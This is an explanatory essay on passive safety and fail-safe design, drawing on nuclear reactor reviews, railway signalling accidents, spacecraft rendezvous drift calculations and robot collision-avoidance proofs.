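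The danger was greatest when operators tried to recover the module. *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module* (March-Leuba, 2020), a memo by a member of the committee, describes several ways this could happen. If operators refilled the vessel, the water would eventually rise above the top of the riser. Natural circulation would then restart and could carry the pure water into the core before it had mixed. A module could therefore be safe if left alone but unsafe during the first steps of recovery, a risk that a grace period does not measure.

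The reactor could also return to criticality more slowly, 24 to 48 hours after shutdown, if the most effective control rod stuck outside a cold core near the end of its fuel cycle. The committee expected the reactor to settle at no more than 2 per cent of full power, which would not harm the fuel. Japan's HTTR reached a similar balance in its test, but American rules require a reactor to stay shut down in such conditions, so NuScale needed an exemption. Most committee members accepted the exemption because the risk was low, though some wanted a better design instead.

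The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025) describes a larger, 250-megawatt module with holes and slots at several heights in the riser, and baskets in the containment holding boron that dissolves into the recirculating water. NuScale no longer asked for the exemption. The calculated margin against the chain reaction restarting was still small, but NuScale had made several cautious assumptions, and NRC staff checked the mixing with their own fluid simulations. The committee asked NuScale to quantify those assumptions and recommended checking the margin again for every new load of fuel. The NRC approved the design at the end of May 2025.

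The same two reviews covered the emergency valves. In 2020 the committee listed valve failure among the largest contributors to the calculated risk. NuScale had already needed to modify the valves after early tests. By 2025 further tests had resolved the committee's doubts about whether they would open on demand.

### What inherent shutdown depends on

The EBR-II tests raised hopes that larger sodium-cooled reactors could also survive a pump failure without a scram. Two American designs of the 1980s, PRISM and SAFR, relied on this ability. At the NRC's request, Van Tuyle, Slovik and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory checked both designs with separate computer models. They mostly reproduced the designers' results but found some cases with very little margin (*Summary of Advanced LMR Evaluations*, 1989).

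They also warned against extrapolating from EBR-II. In a core as small as EBR-II's, many more neutrons escape when sodium boils or drains away, and reactivity falls steeply. In PRISM and SAFR, losing sodium would raise reactivity. Feedback from thermal expansion could still bring the power down, but only if it acted before the sodium boiled.

The PRISM reactor's four pumps moved sodium magnetically and had no heavy rotors to keep them going after a power cut, so the designer, General Electric, added spinning machines to power them for a while. If one pump stopped at once while the other three slowed gradually, and the control rods also failed to drop, the safety margin was nearly zero. Van Tuyle and colleagues thought the chance of one pump failing to slow gradually "has to be significant" and advised General Electric to ensure that three pumps slowing gradually would be enough.

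SAFR's inherent shutdown was not fully independent of its ordinary scram. When hot sodium reached the long shafts that hold the control rods, the shafts would expand and push the rods further into the core. A fault that jammed the rods could therefore block the scram and weaken the inherent shutdown at the same time. SAFR also ran hotter than PRISM, to convert 40 per cent of its heat to electricity instead of 32 per cent, which left it with smaller margins.

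Van Tuyle and colleagues were much more positive about how the two reactors would remove decay heat. Air flowed past the vessel at all times, so nothing had to start. Partly blocked air passages made little difference, which fits the cube-root rule for natural circulation. Even a complete blockage would leave many hours to clear the passages, because the sodium and steel could absorb so much heat.

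### Why the AVR ran hotter than expected

The most serious dispute about pebble-bed reactors concerns normal operation. Germany's AVR had passed its loss-of-cooling tests, but nobody could install thermometers among its moving pebbles. Late in the reactor's life, its operators added graphite spheres containing wires with different melting points. They could tell how hot each sphere had been by checking which wires had melted.

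The fuel spheres in the AVR reactor had been hotter than the models of the time predicted. In 2008 Rainer Moormann, a scientist at the Jülich research centre, put the excess at more than 200 °C. In *A safety re-evaluation of the AVR pebble bed reactor operation*, he blamed the high temperatures for most of the radioactive strontium and caesium that had escaped from the fuel. The contamination in the cooling circuit amounted to several per cent of what a whole core contained, and much of it clung to loose dust.

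Nuclear Engineering International later printed a summary by Moormann and a reply that called Moormann's explanations speculation and said the AVR had closed because it had reached the natural end of its life as a research reactor. The reply did not settle why the core was so hot. *The Re-Evaluation of the AVR Melt-Wire Experiment Using Modern Methods* (2008) notes that engineers often blame both the AVR's unusual layout, in which graphite columns for the control rods stuck out into the core, and features common to all pebble beds. The paper examines how much helium might have bypassed the pebbles through gaps in the graphite. In *The re-evaluation of the AVR melt-wire experiment*, Sen and Viljoen (2012) tested different ways of modelling the same measurements.

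If the AVR's layout caused its hot spots, newer reactors such as the HTR-PM, which keeps its control rods in the reflector around the core, should avoid them. If the cause was how pebbles pack and how helium flows between them, the HTR-PM could have hot spots too. It would still have a larger temperature margin, because its helium leaves the core at 750 °C, whereas the AVR's reached 990 °C.

The contamination matters even if the fuel never overheats in an accident. Moormann (2008), in *Fission Product Transport and Source Terms in HTRs*, found that material already deposited in the cooling circuit dominates the estimated release from a small pebble-bed reactor, particularly in the accidents that designers plan for. A pipe break could blow this material out with the helium. Passive cooling would not prevent this, and neither would the fuel coatings, because the material is already outside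 them.

### Air, water and the missing containment

Air can corrode a gas-cooled reactor's graphite, but mainly if it flows through the core. With a single leak, the helium inside slows the air's entry, but with two leaks at different heights, the hot core acts as a chimney and draws air through. GRS considers two such leaks relatively unlikely and does not count them among the accidents the plant is designed to withstand.

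A single leaking tube in the steam generator is enough to let water into the reactor. The water corrodes the graphite, raises the reactivity and could open the reactor's safety valves. The HTR-PM's designers placed the steam generator lower than the core, which helps without any power. They also rely on isolating the steam generator and releasing its pressure, which requires equipment to operate. The reactor therefore handles a loss of cooling passively but depends partly on active equipment to handle a water leak.

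Either accident could release radioactive material. The HTR-PM's designers rely on a functional containment instead of a pressure-tight building. This is a set of barriers that together limit the release, and the fuel coatings are the most important of them. The designers reason that escaping helium would pressurize a sealed building while the fuel is still intact, so it is better to let that gas out early through filters and to filter later releases at low pressure. The best objection is the AVR's dust, which suggests that the first gas out may not be clean.

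Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued in *"Advanced" Isn't Always Better* (2021) that new reactors without water cooling were not clearly safer than existing ones. Sodium can burn, power can rise rapidly in a fast reactor, and coated fuel can leak if it gets hotter than planned. He wanted regulators to consider requiring prototypes before developers sold commercial plants.

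Developers answer that sodium and helium reactors lack the large volumes of hot pressurized water that containment buildings were invented to hold. The NRC's commissioners largely accepted this in 2018, when they allowed designers to propose a functional containment and justify it by how much radioactive material it would retain. But that justification often relies on the same calculations that predict the fuel's behaviour. A sealed building would still offer some protection if those calculations were wrong, as they were for the AVR, so Lyman's objection is reasonable even for a design that meets every stated limit.

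The first large American test of the policy was Natrium, a sodium-cooled reactor based partly on PRISM that TerraPower is building in Wyoming. NRC staff finished their safety evaluation in December 2025. Lyman objected that they had put off a final judgement on the functional containment until TerraPower applied for an operating licence, by which time adding a conventional containment would be impractical. The commissioners authorized construction in March 2026. American law allows this on a preliminary design, and TerraPower bears the financial risk if the final review goes badly, but it will be much harder for the NRC to require a sealed containment building once the reactor has been built.

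## What railway service records show about signals that fail to red

Few reactor accidents have tested passive safety. Railway signals have a far longer record, because engineers have built them to fail to red since the nineteenth century and some part of a large network breaks every day. Failing to red has worked very well against broken wires and dead batteries, but badly when current reached a circuit that should have had none. In at least one train fire, people died because the crew followed the rule to stop.

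### How a track circuit works

A track circuit uses the rails to detect whether a stretch of line is empty. The American inventor William Robinson first tried a version in which an arriving train completed a circuit and switched on a warning. If a wire broke or the battery went flat, an occupied line looked the same as an empty one. In 1872 Robinson patented the reverse arrangement, the closed track circuit, and railways around the world adopted it.

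Insulated joints divide the line into sections. At one end of a section, a battery or other supply feeds a small current into one rail. The current runs to the far end, passes through the coil of a relay, which is a switch worked by an electromagnet, and returns along the other rail. While current flows, the magnet holds up a piece of iron called the armature, which keeps the contacts for the green light closed. When a train arrives, most of the current flows from one rail to the other through its wheels and axles instead of through the relay. The armature then falls under its own weight, which opens the green circuit and closes the red one.

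Many faults affect a track circuit in the same way as a train. *Track circuits explained* (2019), by Network Rail, which owns most British track, lists a broken rail, a blown fuse, a loose connection and stolen cable among the things that break the circuit. A track circuit can therefore prove that a section is empty but not that it is occupied, as the trade magazine Rail Engineer points out. The circuit is fail-safe against loss of current by the IAEA's definition.

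It is not fail-safe against a bad connection between wheel and rail. Suppose a 3-volt supply feeds the rails through a resistor *R* of 5 ohms, and the relay's coil has a resistance of 10 ohms. The voltage at the relay is

V = 3 × P / (R + P)

where *P* is the combined resistance of the coil and any train beside it. With no train, *P* is 10 ohms and the relay gets 2 volts. Hadaway (1967), in *Fail Safe*, a paper by a London Transport engineer, describes relays that hold until the voltage falls to about half its normal value, so this one should drop at about 1 volt.

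| Condition | *R* | Resistance through the train | Relay voltage | Section appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No train | 5 Ω | – | 2.0 V | Empty |
| Train on clean rails | 5 Ω | 0.5 Ω | 0.3 V | Occupied |
| Train on slightly rusty rails | 5 Ω | 2 Ω | 0.75 V | Occupied |
| Train on very rusty rails | 5 Ω | 5 Ω | 1.2 V | Empty |
| Train on slightly rusty rails, resistor reduced | 2.5 Ω | 2 Ω | 1.2 V | Empty |

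These resistances are only illustrative, but the last two rows correspond to dangers that Rail Engineer describes. Rust, crushed leaves or sand can insulate the wheels from the rails, so that the circuit fails to detect a train. Modern trains make this worse because they are lighter and their disc brakes leave the wheels smooth, so they don't break through the contamination as well as older trains did. Wet ballast, the stone under the track, lets current leak between the rails and makes an empty section look occupied. A technician can fix that by lowering the feed resistance, but once the ballast dries, the circuit may no longer detect trains.

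### Why the relay is heavy

Cutting the current helps only if the relay's armature falls. London Transport's standard relay in the 1960s, which took up about a cubic foot, had large bearings so that it would still move freely after 30 years of vibration beside the line. Hadaway explains that a fault current can melt two metal contacts together, which would keep the green circuit closed after the relay had lost its supply. British engineers therefore made one contact of carbon, which does not readily weld, and the other usually of silver.

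Even silver-and-carbon contacts could weld shut. In *Continental Practice and Policy on Fail Safe*, Oehler (1967) showed British signal engineers a photograph of one that lightning had welded. Engineers in Switzerland, Germany, Austria and Scandinavia accepted that a relay might stick and designed circuits to detect this. They used smaller relays with silver on both sides of each contact, and joined all the contacts rigidly so that the position of one showed the position of the rest. Each step in an operation could start only after a contact had confirmed the previous step.

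Oehler gives the example of a track relay that sticks in the raised position as a train passes a signal. That signal stays green when it should return to red. But the signal behind it can't clear for another train until a contact has confirmed that the one ahead is red, so it stays red and still protects the first train. The signaller also notices that something is wrong, which matters because the method assumes that somebody will repair one fault before a second can combine with it.

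London Transport used some of both approaches on the automatic Victoria line, which opened in 1968. It put two relays in each unit and wired their contacts in series, so that both had to close before current could flow. Let *p* be the chance that a relay sticks closed and *q* the chance that it fails to close when it should. If the relays fail independently:

| Arrangement | Chance of a false green | Chance of a needless red |
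|---|---|---|
| One relay | *p* | *q* |
| Two in series | *p*² | about 2*q* |
| Two in parallel | about 2*p* | *q*² |

If one relay has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false green, two in series would cut that chance to one in a trillion if they failed independently, but would also double the number of needless reds. The real gain is smaller because lightning or a bad batch of relays could affect both at once.

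### How electronics copy a falling weight

Unlike a relay, a transistor has no armature that drops when power is lost, and it can fail with its output stuck on or off. In 1967 Hadaway considered semiconductors generally unsuitable for fail-safe work. Engineers have since achieved the relay's bias toward red by comparing the outputs of several processors.

British Rail introduced its Solid State Interlocking in 1985. An interlocking is the equipment that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes. Three processors run the same logic, and at least two must produce matching outputs. If one differs, the other two can blow a fuse that disconnects it. If no two match, the system shuts down. The units beside the track receive regular messages and turn their signals to red when the messages stop. A relay also fails to red when it loses its input, but in this system some electronics have to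 work correctly for a fault to stop the messages.

Axle counters, which many railways now use instead of track circuits, need a similar rule. They count the wheels that enter and leave a section. A power failure erases the count, so the equipment restarts with the section marked as occupied, and staff have to make sure the section is empty before they reset the equipment.

Comparison cannot catch a mistake that all the processors share. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's railway regulator, gives several examples in its *Strategy for regulation of health and safety risks* (2017). At Peterborough, Shenfield, Rugby, Milton Keynes, Tonbridge and Glasgow Central, people had entered wrong data about the local track, and the interlockings let trains into sections that were already occupied, though none collided.

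On the Cambrian line in Wales, a signalling computer restarted automatically in October 2017 without reloading its temporary speed restrictions, according to *Summary of learning* (2023) from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch. A screen wrongly showed them as loaded. Four trains ran without the restrictions, and one approached a level crossing much too fast to give people crossing there enough warning. When the data was missing, the computer defaulted to allowing normal speed. A default closer to the track circuit's would have kept trains slow until the data loaded.

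### How often signals fail the wrong way

Railway engineers call a failure "wrong-side" if it leaves a less safe condition, such as a false green, and "right-side" if it doesn't, such as a needless red. Hadaway quotes American figures for 1965, when railroads reported 28,082 signals that were too restrictive and 52 that falsely showed proceed, on about 172,000 miles of track. That is about 540 right-side failures for each false proceed signal, and one false proceed signal a year for every 3,300 miles of track.

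Hadaway gives the ratio as 4,600 to one, but this does not follow from those counts. He used it to estimate that London Transport should have a wrong-side failure about once every nine years, and thought this roughly matched experience. With the correct ratio, the American record implies about one wrong-side failure a year. Either London Transport's equipment was much better than the American equipment or some of its failures went unnoticed.

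The latest edition of ORR's *Command, control and signalling* warns that British data may still be incomplete or skewed because some failures go unnoticed. In older signal boxes, a signaller may discover that a track circuit has missed a train only by looking at the right part of a panel at the right moment. The document ranks wrong-side failures and overspeeding as the most significant signalling risks and describes them as infrequent, but gives no rate.

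The text of ORR's *Common Safety Indicators* (2026) covers deaths and injuries. The regulator puts its counts of accident precursors, which include wrong-side failures, in a separate data table. In 2024, significant accidents of all kinds caused 4.05 passenger casualties per billion kilometres run by passenger trains, with each serious injury counted as a tenth of a death. The weighted average for 2020 to 2024 was 2.24. Signalling faults can account for only some of these few casualties, and casualty rates are a poor measure of how often a signal wrongly shows green without causing harm.

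Investigations give a rough lower limit on the rate of wrong-side failures. RAIB's summary covers six incidents between 2016 and 2022 in which people misapplied design standards or testing procedures and compromised a train control system. British main-line trains run about half a billion kilometres a year, so this is about one investigated incident per 600 million kilometres. The true rate must be higher because RAIB investigates only some incidents.

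Fatal accidents are rarer still. In 2017 ORR described the 1988 crash at Clapham Junction as the last British accident of its kind. Even with none in the following 28 years or so, the true rate could be as high as one every nine years, at 95 per cent confidence. The record since 2017 is less certain because a passenger train collision at Bedford in 2026 killed a driver, and ORR says its causes are still under investigation.

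### Current where there should be none

Hadaway drew a deliberately bad signal circuit to show what designers give up when they make signals fail to red. Current turned the signal red, and without current it was green. The design was useless because a broken wire would have caused a false green. But it had one advantage over the normal circuit, because stray current from another wire would have turned the signal red instead of green, as it can in the normal circuit.

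Engineers accept this weakness because broken wires and failed supplies are much more common than false feeds. They try to keep stray current out with heavy insulation, separate return wires and screened cables that blow a fuse if the insulation fails. These measures depend on workmanship, unlike the protection against lost current, which is built into the circuit's design.

That workmanship failed at **Clapham Junction**, in south London. During a resignalling project in late 1988, an overworked technician left an old wire connected at one end, with the other end bare and close to a relay. About two weeks later, work on a neighbouring relay moved the wire so that it touched its old terminal. On the morning of 12 December, the wire fed current to a signal's relay, bypassing the track circuit's contact. The track circuit had detected a train ahead but could no longer turn the signal red.

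The driver of that train had stopped to report a signal that had changed unexpectedly. This was the cautious choice, but it was safe only if the signal behind the train worked. That signal should have been red but wasn't, and the next train passed it and ran into the back of the stationary one. The collision pushed the moving train into the path of a third. The crash killed 35 people and injured nearly 500.

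At Fort Totten, in Washington, DC, the stray current got into the train detector itself. The city's Metro used track circuits that sent an audio-frequency signal through the rails to an electronic receiver. On 22 June 2009, the transmitter for one section was producing an unintended oscillation, which leaked through the metal equipment rack into the receiver and mimicked the signal of an empty track. When a train stopped in that section, the control system no longer detected it. The automatic controls sent the next train a command to speed up, and its operator saw the stationary train too late to stop. The collision killed nine people, including the operator.

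The section had been unreliable since a crew replaced part of the circuit five days earlier. The system had also lost track of other trains there, but most were going fast enough to coast into the next section, where it detected them again. After a similar fault nearly caused collisions in 2005, Metro engineers developed a test that involved placing a metal bar across the rails in the middle of a section as well as at its ends. The test would have revealed this fault, but the crew did not carry it out. The control centre also received thousands of track circuit alarms every week, which made another one easy to miss.

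A circuit that accepts only a coded pattern gives some protection against stray current, as on the Victoria line, where trains needed pulses at set rates in both rails. But at Fort Totten the false signal came from the circuit's own transmitter, so it carried the correct pattern. These two railway circuits failed because they received current they should not have, and a design that defaults to stop when power fails does not protect against that. Fukushima's condenser valves, by contrast, closed because a circuit had lost current.

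British railways tightened their rules for installing and testing signals after Clapham, yet a similar mistake happened at South Wingfield, Derbyshire, in October 2022. RAIB's *Report 11/2023* (2023) found that a crew had crossed the wires for the red and yellow lights when reconnecting a cable overnight, and that the testers had missed it. A train travelling at 100 miles an hour met an unexpected red and stopped 760 metres past it. With that train in the section, the signal should have shown red to the next one, but it showed yellow.

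RAIB's *Two trains in the same signal section at South Wingfield, Derbyshire* (2023) describes a signal that failed dangerously. The signallers could neither see what colour it was showing nor turn it red, because design practice in 1969 had not required either. Alert staff prevented a collision. A signaller had phoned the second train's driver to warn of trouble ahead, so the train was travelling at only about 20 miles an hour and stopped 75 metres behind the first.

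### Making the train stop

A signal's relay needs no power to stay in its red state, but the red lamp does, so signals have spare filaments and standby batteries. If the lamp fails completely, the equipment can hold the previous signal at red. A red light does not physically stop a train, and Hadaway thought that only a device such as the trainstop made the whole system fail-safe. A trainstop is an arm beside the track that a spring raises when the signal is red. If a train passes, the arm strikes a lever on the train and applies the brakes.

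Britain fitted its main lines with a cheaper system, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). It uses transmitters at the more dangerous signals to trigger the brakes on a train that passes a red or approaches it too fast. On trains with older versions, a damaged antenna can disable the system without warning the driver. At Greenford in 2014, TPWS did not stop a train that passed two red signals, because it had switched itself off before departure. TPWS is therefore not fail-safe against some of its own faults, but ORR reports an estimate that it removed about 85 per cent of the main-line risk from trains passing red signals. Installing it was better than leaving that risk uncontrolled while waiting for a fail-safe system that the railway could not afford to install everywhere.

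Train brakes partly follow the fail-safe pattern. In the earliest air brakes, the driver sent compressed air down a pipe to push the brakes on, so a burst pipe left the train without brakes. George Westinghouse reversed this in 1872 with the automatic air brake. Each vehicle carries a tank of compressed air that the locomotive fills through the pipe. When the pressure in the pipe falls, because the driver releases air or a coupling breaks, a valve on each vehicle lets air from its tank push the brakes on. If a train splits in two, the brakes therefore come on in both halves.

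The force on the wheels still comes from stored air, which leaks. Like the spinning rotors that kept EBR-II's pumps turning, the tanks provide safety for a limited time. A parked train therefore needs hand brakes, which hold by friction once someone has tightened them.

On the night of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train of 72 oil tank cars on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. He applied seven hand brakes and left on the locomotives' air brakes, which needed a continuing supply of pressure. He did not apply the tank cars' automatic brakes, which were a separate system. His test of the hand brakes was misleading because the locomotive brakes were helping to hold the train.

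Later that night a fire broke out on the leading locomotive. Firefighters shut down its engine, which also stopped the compressor that made up for leaks. The locomotive brakes slowly lost pressure, and about an hour later they could no longer hold the train. The valves on the tank cars didn't apply the cars' brakes, because they don't respond to very slow leaks, so that small losses don't stop a moving train. The train rolled about 11 kilometres into the town of Lac-Mégantic, reached 105 kilometres an hour and derailed. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

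Canadian investigators found that the train needed at least 17 hand brakes. They also found that a safety device on the locomotive could have applied the brakes on the whole train when the firefighters cut its electrical power, but nobody had wired it to do so. The firefighters had shut down the engine to make the burning locomotive safe. While the compressor was still running, it was not apparent that the train was unsecured.

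Brakes also need grip, so a train can still slide when the signal is red and its brakes are working. In October 2024 two trains collided at Talerddig in Wales, and one passenger died. RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* attributes the collision to slippery rails, the speed of one train and the failure of its sanders, which drop sand on the rails to improve grip.

### When stopping made things worse

Signals are designed to fail to red on the assumption that a stationary train is safe. Early on 6 November 1972, a fire broke out in the dining car of a Japanese sleeper express in the Hokuriku Tunnel, which is nearly 14 kilometres long. Japanese National Railways rules required a burning train to stop at once, so the crew stopped it inside the tunnel. They tried to uncouple the burning car and pull the rest of the train away, but the overhead wires lost power before they could finish. Smoke filled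 the tunnel. Thirty people died and more than 700 were injured.

The crew had little reason to do anything else. In 1969 another express had caught fire in the same tunnel. Its driver kept going, and firefighters put out the fire outside, but the railway disciplined him for breaking the rule to stop. After the 1972 disaster, the railway withdrew the punishment, tested burning carriages in motion, and changed the rule so that a train on fire in a tunnel should keep going until it has left the tunnel.

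The old rule of stopping was reasonable in the open, where passengers can get out and moving air may feed the flames. In a tunnel, smoke was a greater danger than movement, and stopping left the train dependent on an electricity supply that the fire could cut. The new rule works only if the train can still move, so the railway now relies on a backup maneuver instead of a resting state that requires nothing. This is the better choice in a long tunnel, provided the power, the track ahead and the train's brakes allow the train to get out.

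Switching off a doubtful system can also replace one risk with another. Network Rail switched off an electronic warning system at the Hockham Road level crossing, in eastern England, because it could not establish that the system met the required safety level. This removed the risk of a false green light, but people who wanted to cross then had to phone the signaller, and their safety depended entirely on the attention of whoever answered. In April 2016 a shift supervisor overlooked an approaching train and gave a tractor driver permission to cross, according to ORR's *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025). The collision seriously injured the tractor driver.

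The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever a signal fails to red. ORR considers stopping trains "safe in the short term", but passengers need to get home. Once people decide that the trains have waited long enough, staff move them by verbal instructions and at reduced speed. These procedures have few engineering controls and depend on good communication.

### The price of stopping

J. F. H. Tyler of British Railways, who opened the discussion of Hadaway's paper, put traffic at Waterloo station in London at about 430,000 trains a year, with one signalling equipment failure for every 4,800 trains. That is about 90 failures a year, and a single failure can delay many trains. According to Rail Engineer, managers on London's Victoria line expected remote monitoring of the track circuits to save passengers 39,000 hours of delay a year.

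Suppose an hour of delay were as bad as losing an hour of life, which greatly overstates the harm. Then 39,000 hours of delay a year would be as bad as the death, about every nine years, of one person with 40 years left to live. A single crash like Clapham would do more harm than three centuries of that delay. So a railway can reasonably accept many needless reds to prevent one false green, as long as the false green would probably have led to a crash. Most false greens don't lead to a crash, because that also requires another train in the wrong place and nobody noticing in time.

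Critics in the 1960s made a better argument in an article on automatic landing systems for aircraft, which Hadaway discusses. They objected that the Victoria line's engineers were pursuing absolute safety instead of calculating an acceptable failure rate. Cheaper signalling could lower fares and draw people out of their cars, and driving was much more dangerous than taking the train. Hadaway's own figures for 1964 show 12.6 deaths per billion passenger-miles in cars and taxis, against 0.22 on the railways. At those rates, if the cost or delay of safer signalling had moved 2 per cent of rail travel onto the roads, the extra road deaths would have exceeded all the passenger deaths on the railways that year.

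Hadaway answered that failure rates from aircraft or computers do not transfer to equipment that has to survive decades of vibration, damp and dirt. By the time a railway has gathered its own figures, engineers have moved on to a different design. This is a good reason to distrust a calculated failure rate, but it doesn't answer the point about the roads. He also asked what the article's author would do on the day the calculated accident was due. That objection fails because a failure rate is an average and doesn't predict when an accident will happen.

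His strongest point was that trains, unlike aircraft in flight, can stop. An aircraft that loses its controls needs a spare system that works, so its designers have to estimate how often all the spares will fail together. Railway engineers can make most faults stop the train, which then needs no spare, at least for a while, and they would be foolish to give up that advantage to save money on relays.

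Railways have since found that they can reduce the delay without accepting more false greens. Equipment that monitors the current in a track circuit can reveal a fault while the circuit still works, so technicians can repair the fault before it stops trains. ORR values this for safety as well as punctuality, because with fewer failures, staff move trains without the protection of signals less often.

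## What orbital proofs and driverless-car records show about losing control in motion

A train that loses its signal can usually stop and wait, but a spacecraft whose engines fail near a space station has nothing to brake against and keeps moving along its orbit. Mission planners therefore look for approach paths on which a drifting craft would miss the station. Designers of driverless cars have to decide whether a car in trouble should stop where it is or first drive to a better place to stop, and both choices have caused harm.

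### How an unpowered spacecraft drifts

In *Rendezvous Mission Risk Reduction Through Passive Safety Analysis*, Goggin and Spencer (2018) describe a rendezvous as passively safe if no collision will occur when a fault takes away the ability to maneuver. This is the zero-input condition applied to an orbit.

Planners calculate the drift with the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, which describe how one craft moves relative to another in a circular orbit. Berning, Burnett and Bieniawski (2024), in *Chance-Constrained, Drift-Safe Guidance for Spacecraft Rendezvous*, give the solution for any length of time. Let *x* be the craft's height above the station, *y* its distance ahead of the station along the orbit, *v*<sub>y</sub> its speed in that direction, and *n* the angle in radians that the station covers each second. Over one full orbit, *y* changes by

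Δy = −12πx₀ − (6π/n)·v<sub>y0</sub>

The zeros mark the values at the start of the drift. A craft below the station follows a shorter orbit and so pulls ahead. If it starts 10 metres too low, with no speed relative to the station, it will be 377 metres further ahead after one orbit. A craft can therefore stay beside the station without thrust only if it is on the station's own orbital path.

The drift is zero when

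v<sub>y0</sub> = −2n·x₀

At an altitude of about 400 kilometres, the orbital rate *n* is 0.00113 radians per second and an orbit takes 93 minutes. A craft 100 metres above the station must be moving backward at 0.23 metres per second relative to it to trace a closed loop and return to the same point after each orbit.

The drift formula does not include speed toward or away from the Earth. A push straight up or down sends the craft around a loop but causes no lasting drift. A push forward or backward changes how long each orbit takes, so the craft drifts farther with every orbit.

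### Two ways to move 750 metres

Suppose a craft is waiting 1,000 metres behind the station, on the same orbital path, and has to move to a point 250 metres behind it. It needs one burn to leave and another to stop.

A radial burn, straight toward the Earth, moves the craft forward by 4*v*/*n* in half an orbit. The speed it needs is

v = 750 × 0.00113 / 4 ≈ 0.21 m/s

An along-track burn moves the craft by 6π*v*/*n* in a full orbit, so it needs

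v = 750 × 0.00113 / 6π ≈ 0.045 m/s

This burn points backward. Slowing down drops the craft into a lower, faster orbit, which lets it catch up.

| | Radial burn | Along-track burn |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 250 m | 46 minutes | 93 minutes |
| Speed change for both burns | 0.42 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
| Position one orbit after the first burn, if the stopping burn fails | 1,000 m behind | 250 m behind |
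| Position after two orbits | 1,000 m behind | 500 m ahead |

A craft that fails to stop after the radial burn swings back to where it started, while one that fails to stop after the along-track burn carries on past the station. By the same equations, it would pass about 150 metres below, inside the 200-metre keep-out sphere around the International Space Station. But if the hop were from 1,000 to 500 metres, the same failure would make the craft hit the station one orbit later.

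The safer transfer takes half the time but needs nearly five times the speed change, and therefore roughly five times the propellant. Half a metre per second is a small speed change to accept for safety near a station, but it matters more for a craft that has to make many approaches on one tank.

The radial transfer is also safe if the stopping burn fires only partly, because the craft still swings back, though less far. It is unsafe if the burn runs too long. A stopping burn that overruns by a third puts the craft on a new loop that reaches the station half an orbit later.

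### Safe for how long

When other space agencies proposed cargo ships for the station in the 1990s, NASA settled on how long a ship must be able to drift safely. Lane (2015), in *From Where did the Visiting Vehicle Requirements Come*, explains that NASA drew an "approach ellipsoid" around the station, which let its partners design their own trajectories while keeping clear boundaries for judging the safety margin. This method includes a "24 hour safe trajectory". Berning and colleagues also say that spacecraft are commonly required to stay out of a keep-out sphere for 24 hours.

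A day is about 15.5 orbits, long enough for small errors to grow. In one example, Berning and colleagues assume errors in a burn's direction that would give the radial transfer up to about 0.9 millimetres per second of unwanted along-track speed, at three standard deviations. By the drift formula, the loop would then drift about 15 metres along the orbit on each revolution. If it drifted toward the station, its near end would enter the 200-metre sphere after about five hours and almost reach the station after a day. A one-metre error in height would move the loop farther, by 38 metres per orbit.

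With errors of this size, the radial transfer is therefore passively safe for a few hours, but planners could not count on it for 24 hours.

Berning and colleagues at the space company Blue Origin account for such errors during planning. Designers had usually chosen waypoints by hand, checked how far errors could spread the possible paths, and started again if any came too close. With the new method, a computer adjusts the timing, direction and size of the burns while keeping the spread of drift paths outside the sphere.

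In one worked example of a safe long-range approach, the craft starts 17.5 kilometres behind the target and 4 kilometres below it. In this lower orbit it gains on the target at almost 7 metres per second, so if its first burn fails, it passes underneath about 43 minutes later and keeps going. If the burns work, it climbs to 1.4 kilometres below the target and then to a holding point 750 metres ahead of it. At three standard deviations, none of the drift paths enters a 150-metre sphere around the target.

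The Space Shuttle *Endeavour* tested sensors for a new spacecraft on a similar path in 2011, after undocking from the station. Stuit's *Designing the STS-134 Re-Rendezvous* describes a trajectory that made the shuttle stop approaching at its closest planned point and then drift down and away from the station. The shuttle would already be drifting away when the crew used one more burn to leave faster.

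These results rest on a simplified model that assumes a circular target orbit, distances that are small compared with the orbit, and instantaneous burns. The model leaves out air drag, which is slight at 400 kilometres but acts continuously and slows some craft more than others. The three-sigma result also assumes that the planners have estimated the errors correctly. The drift analysis covers missed burns, but not a leaking valve that pushes the craft gently for hours.

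No trajectory can be passively safe all the way to the dock, because it must eventually meet the station. Lane's slides mark a range below which navigation is no longer accurate enough for planned burns, and the craft has to switch to "forced motion", steering along a set line. Closer in, planners rely more on a backup maneuver. Starek, Barbee and Pavone use a standard they call active safety, which allows the craft to pass only through states from which a single burn could carry it clear.

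### A robot that is at rest when the collision comes

Roboticists use "passive" for a weaker guarantee. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) defines passive motion safety as a guarantee that the robot will be at rest if a collision occurs.

Bouraine and colleagues chose this standard because they could not guarantee that no collision would ever happen, and they thought it "better [to] guarantee less than guarantee nothing". If a robot's designer knows only that a pedestrian's top speed is 1.5 metres per second, the pedestrian could be anywhere within 15 metres after ten seconds. That area keeps growing until it covers every place the robot could go. Earlier researchers had proved that collisions were avoidable if the robot was several times faster than everything around it, but few robots are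 that fast.

The robot may enter only states from which it can brake to a stop before anything reaches it. It treats every point at the edge of its view as a possible moving object, because someone could step out from behind a parked van. If everything that moves follows the same rule, no collisions happen.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved such a guarantee with a computer program that checks each step of the reasoning. In their model, the obstacle chooses any velocity up to a maximum *V*. The robot may brake at any time, may stay still if it has stopped, and may accelerate only if its distance from every obstacle is greater than

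v²/2b + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V))

Here *v* is the robot's speed, *b* its braking power, *A* its greatest acceleration and *ε* the longest time between its decisions. The first term is the robot's stopping distance. The second is how far the obstacle can travel while the robot brakes, and the last accounts for what both can do before the robot can next react.

Suppose a delivery robot is moving at 2 metres per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared and accelerate at 1, and decides what to do ten times a second. It needs 1.0 metre to stop, and a pedestrian walking at up to 1.5 metres per second can cover 1.5 metres in that time. Accelerating for the tenth of a second before its next decision adds about 0.5 metres, so the robot may accelerate only if the pedestrian is more than 3 metres away.

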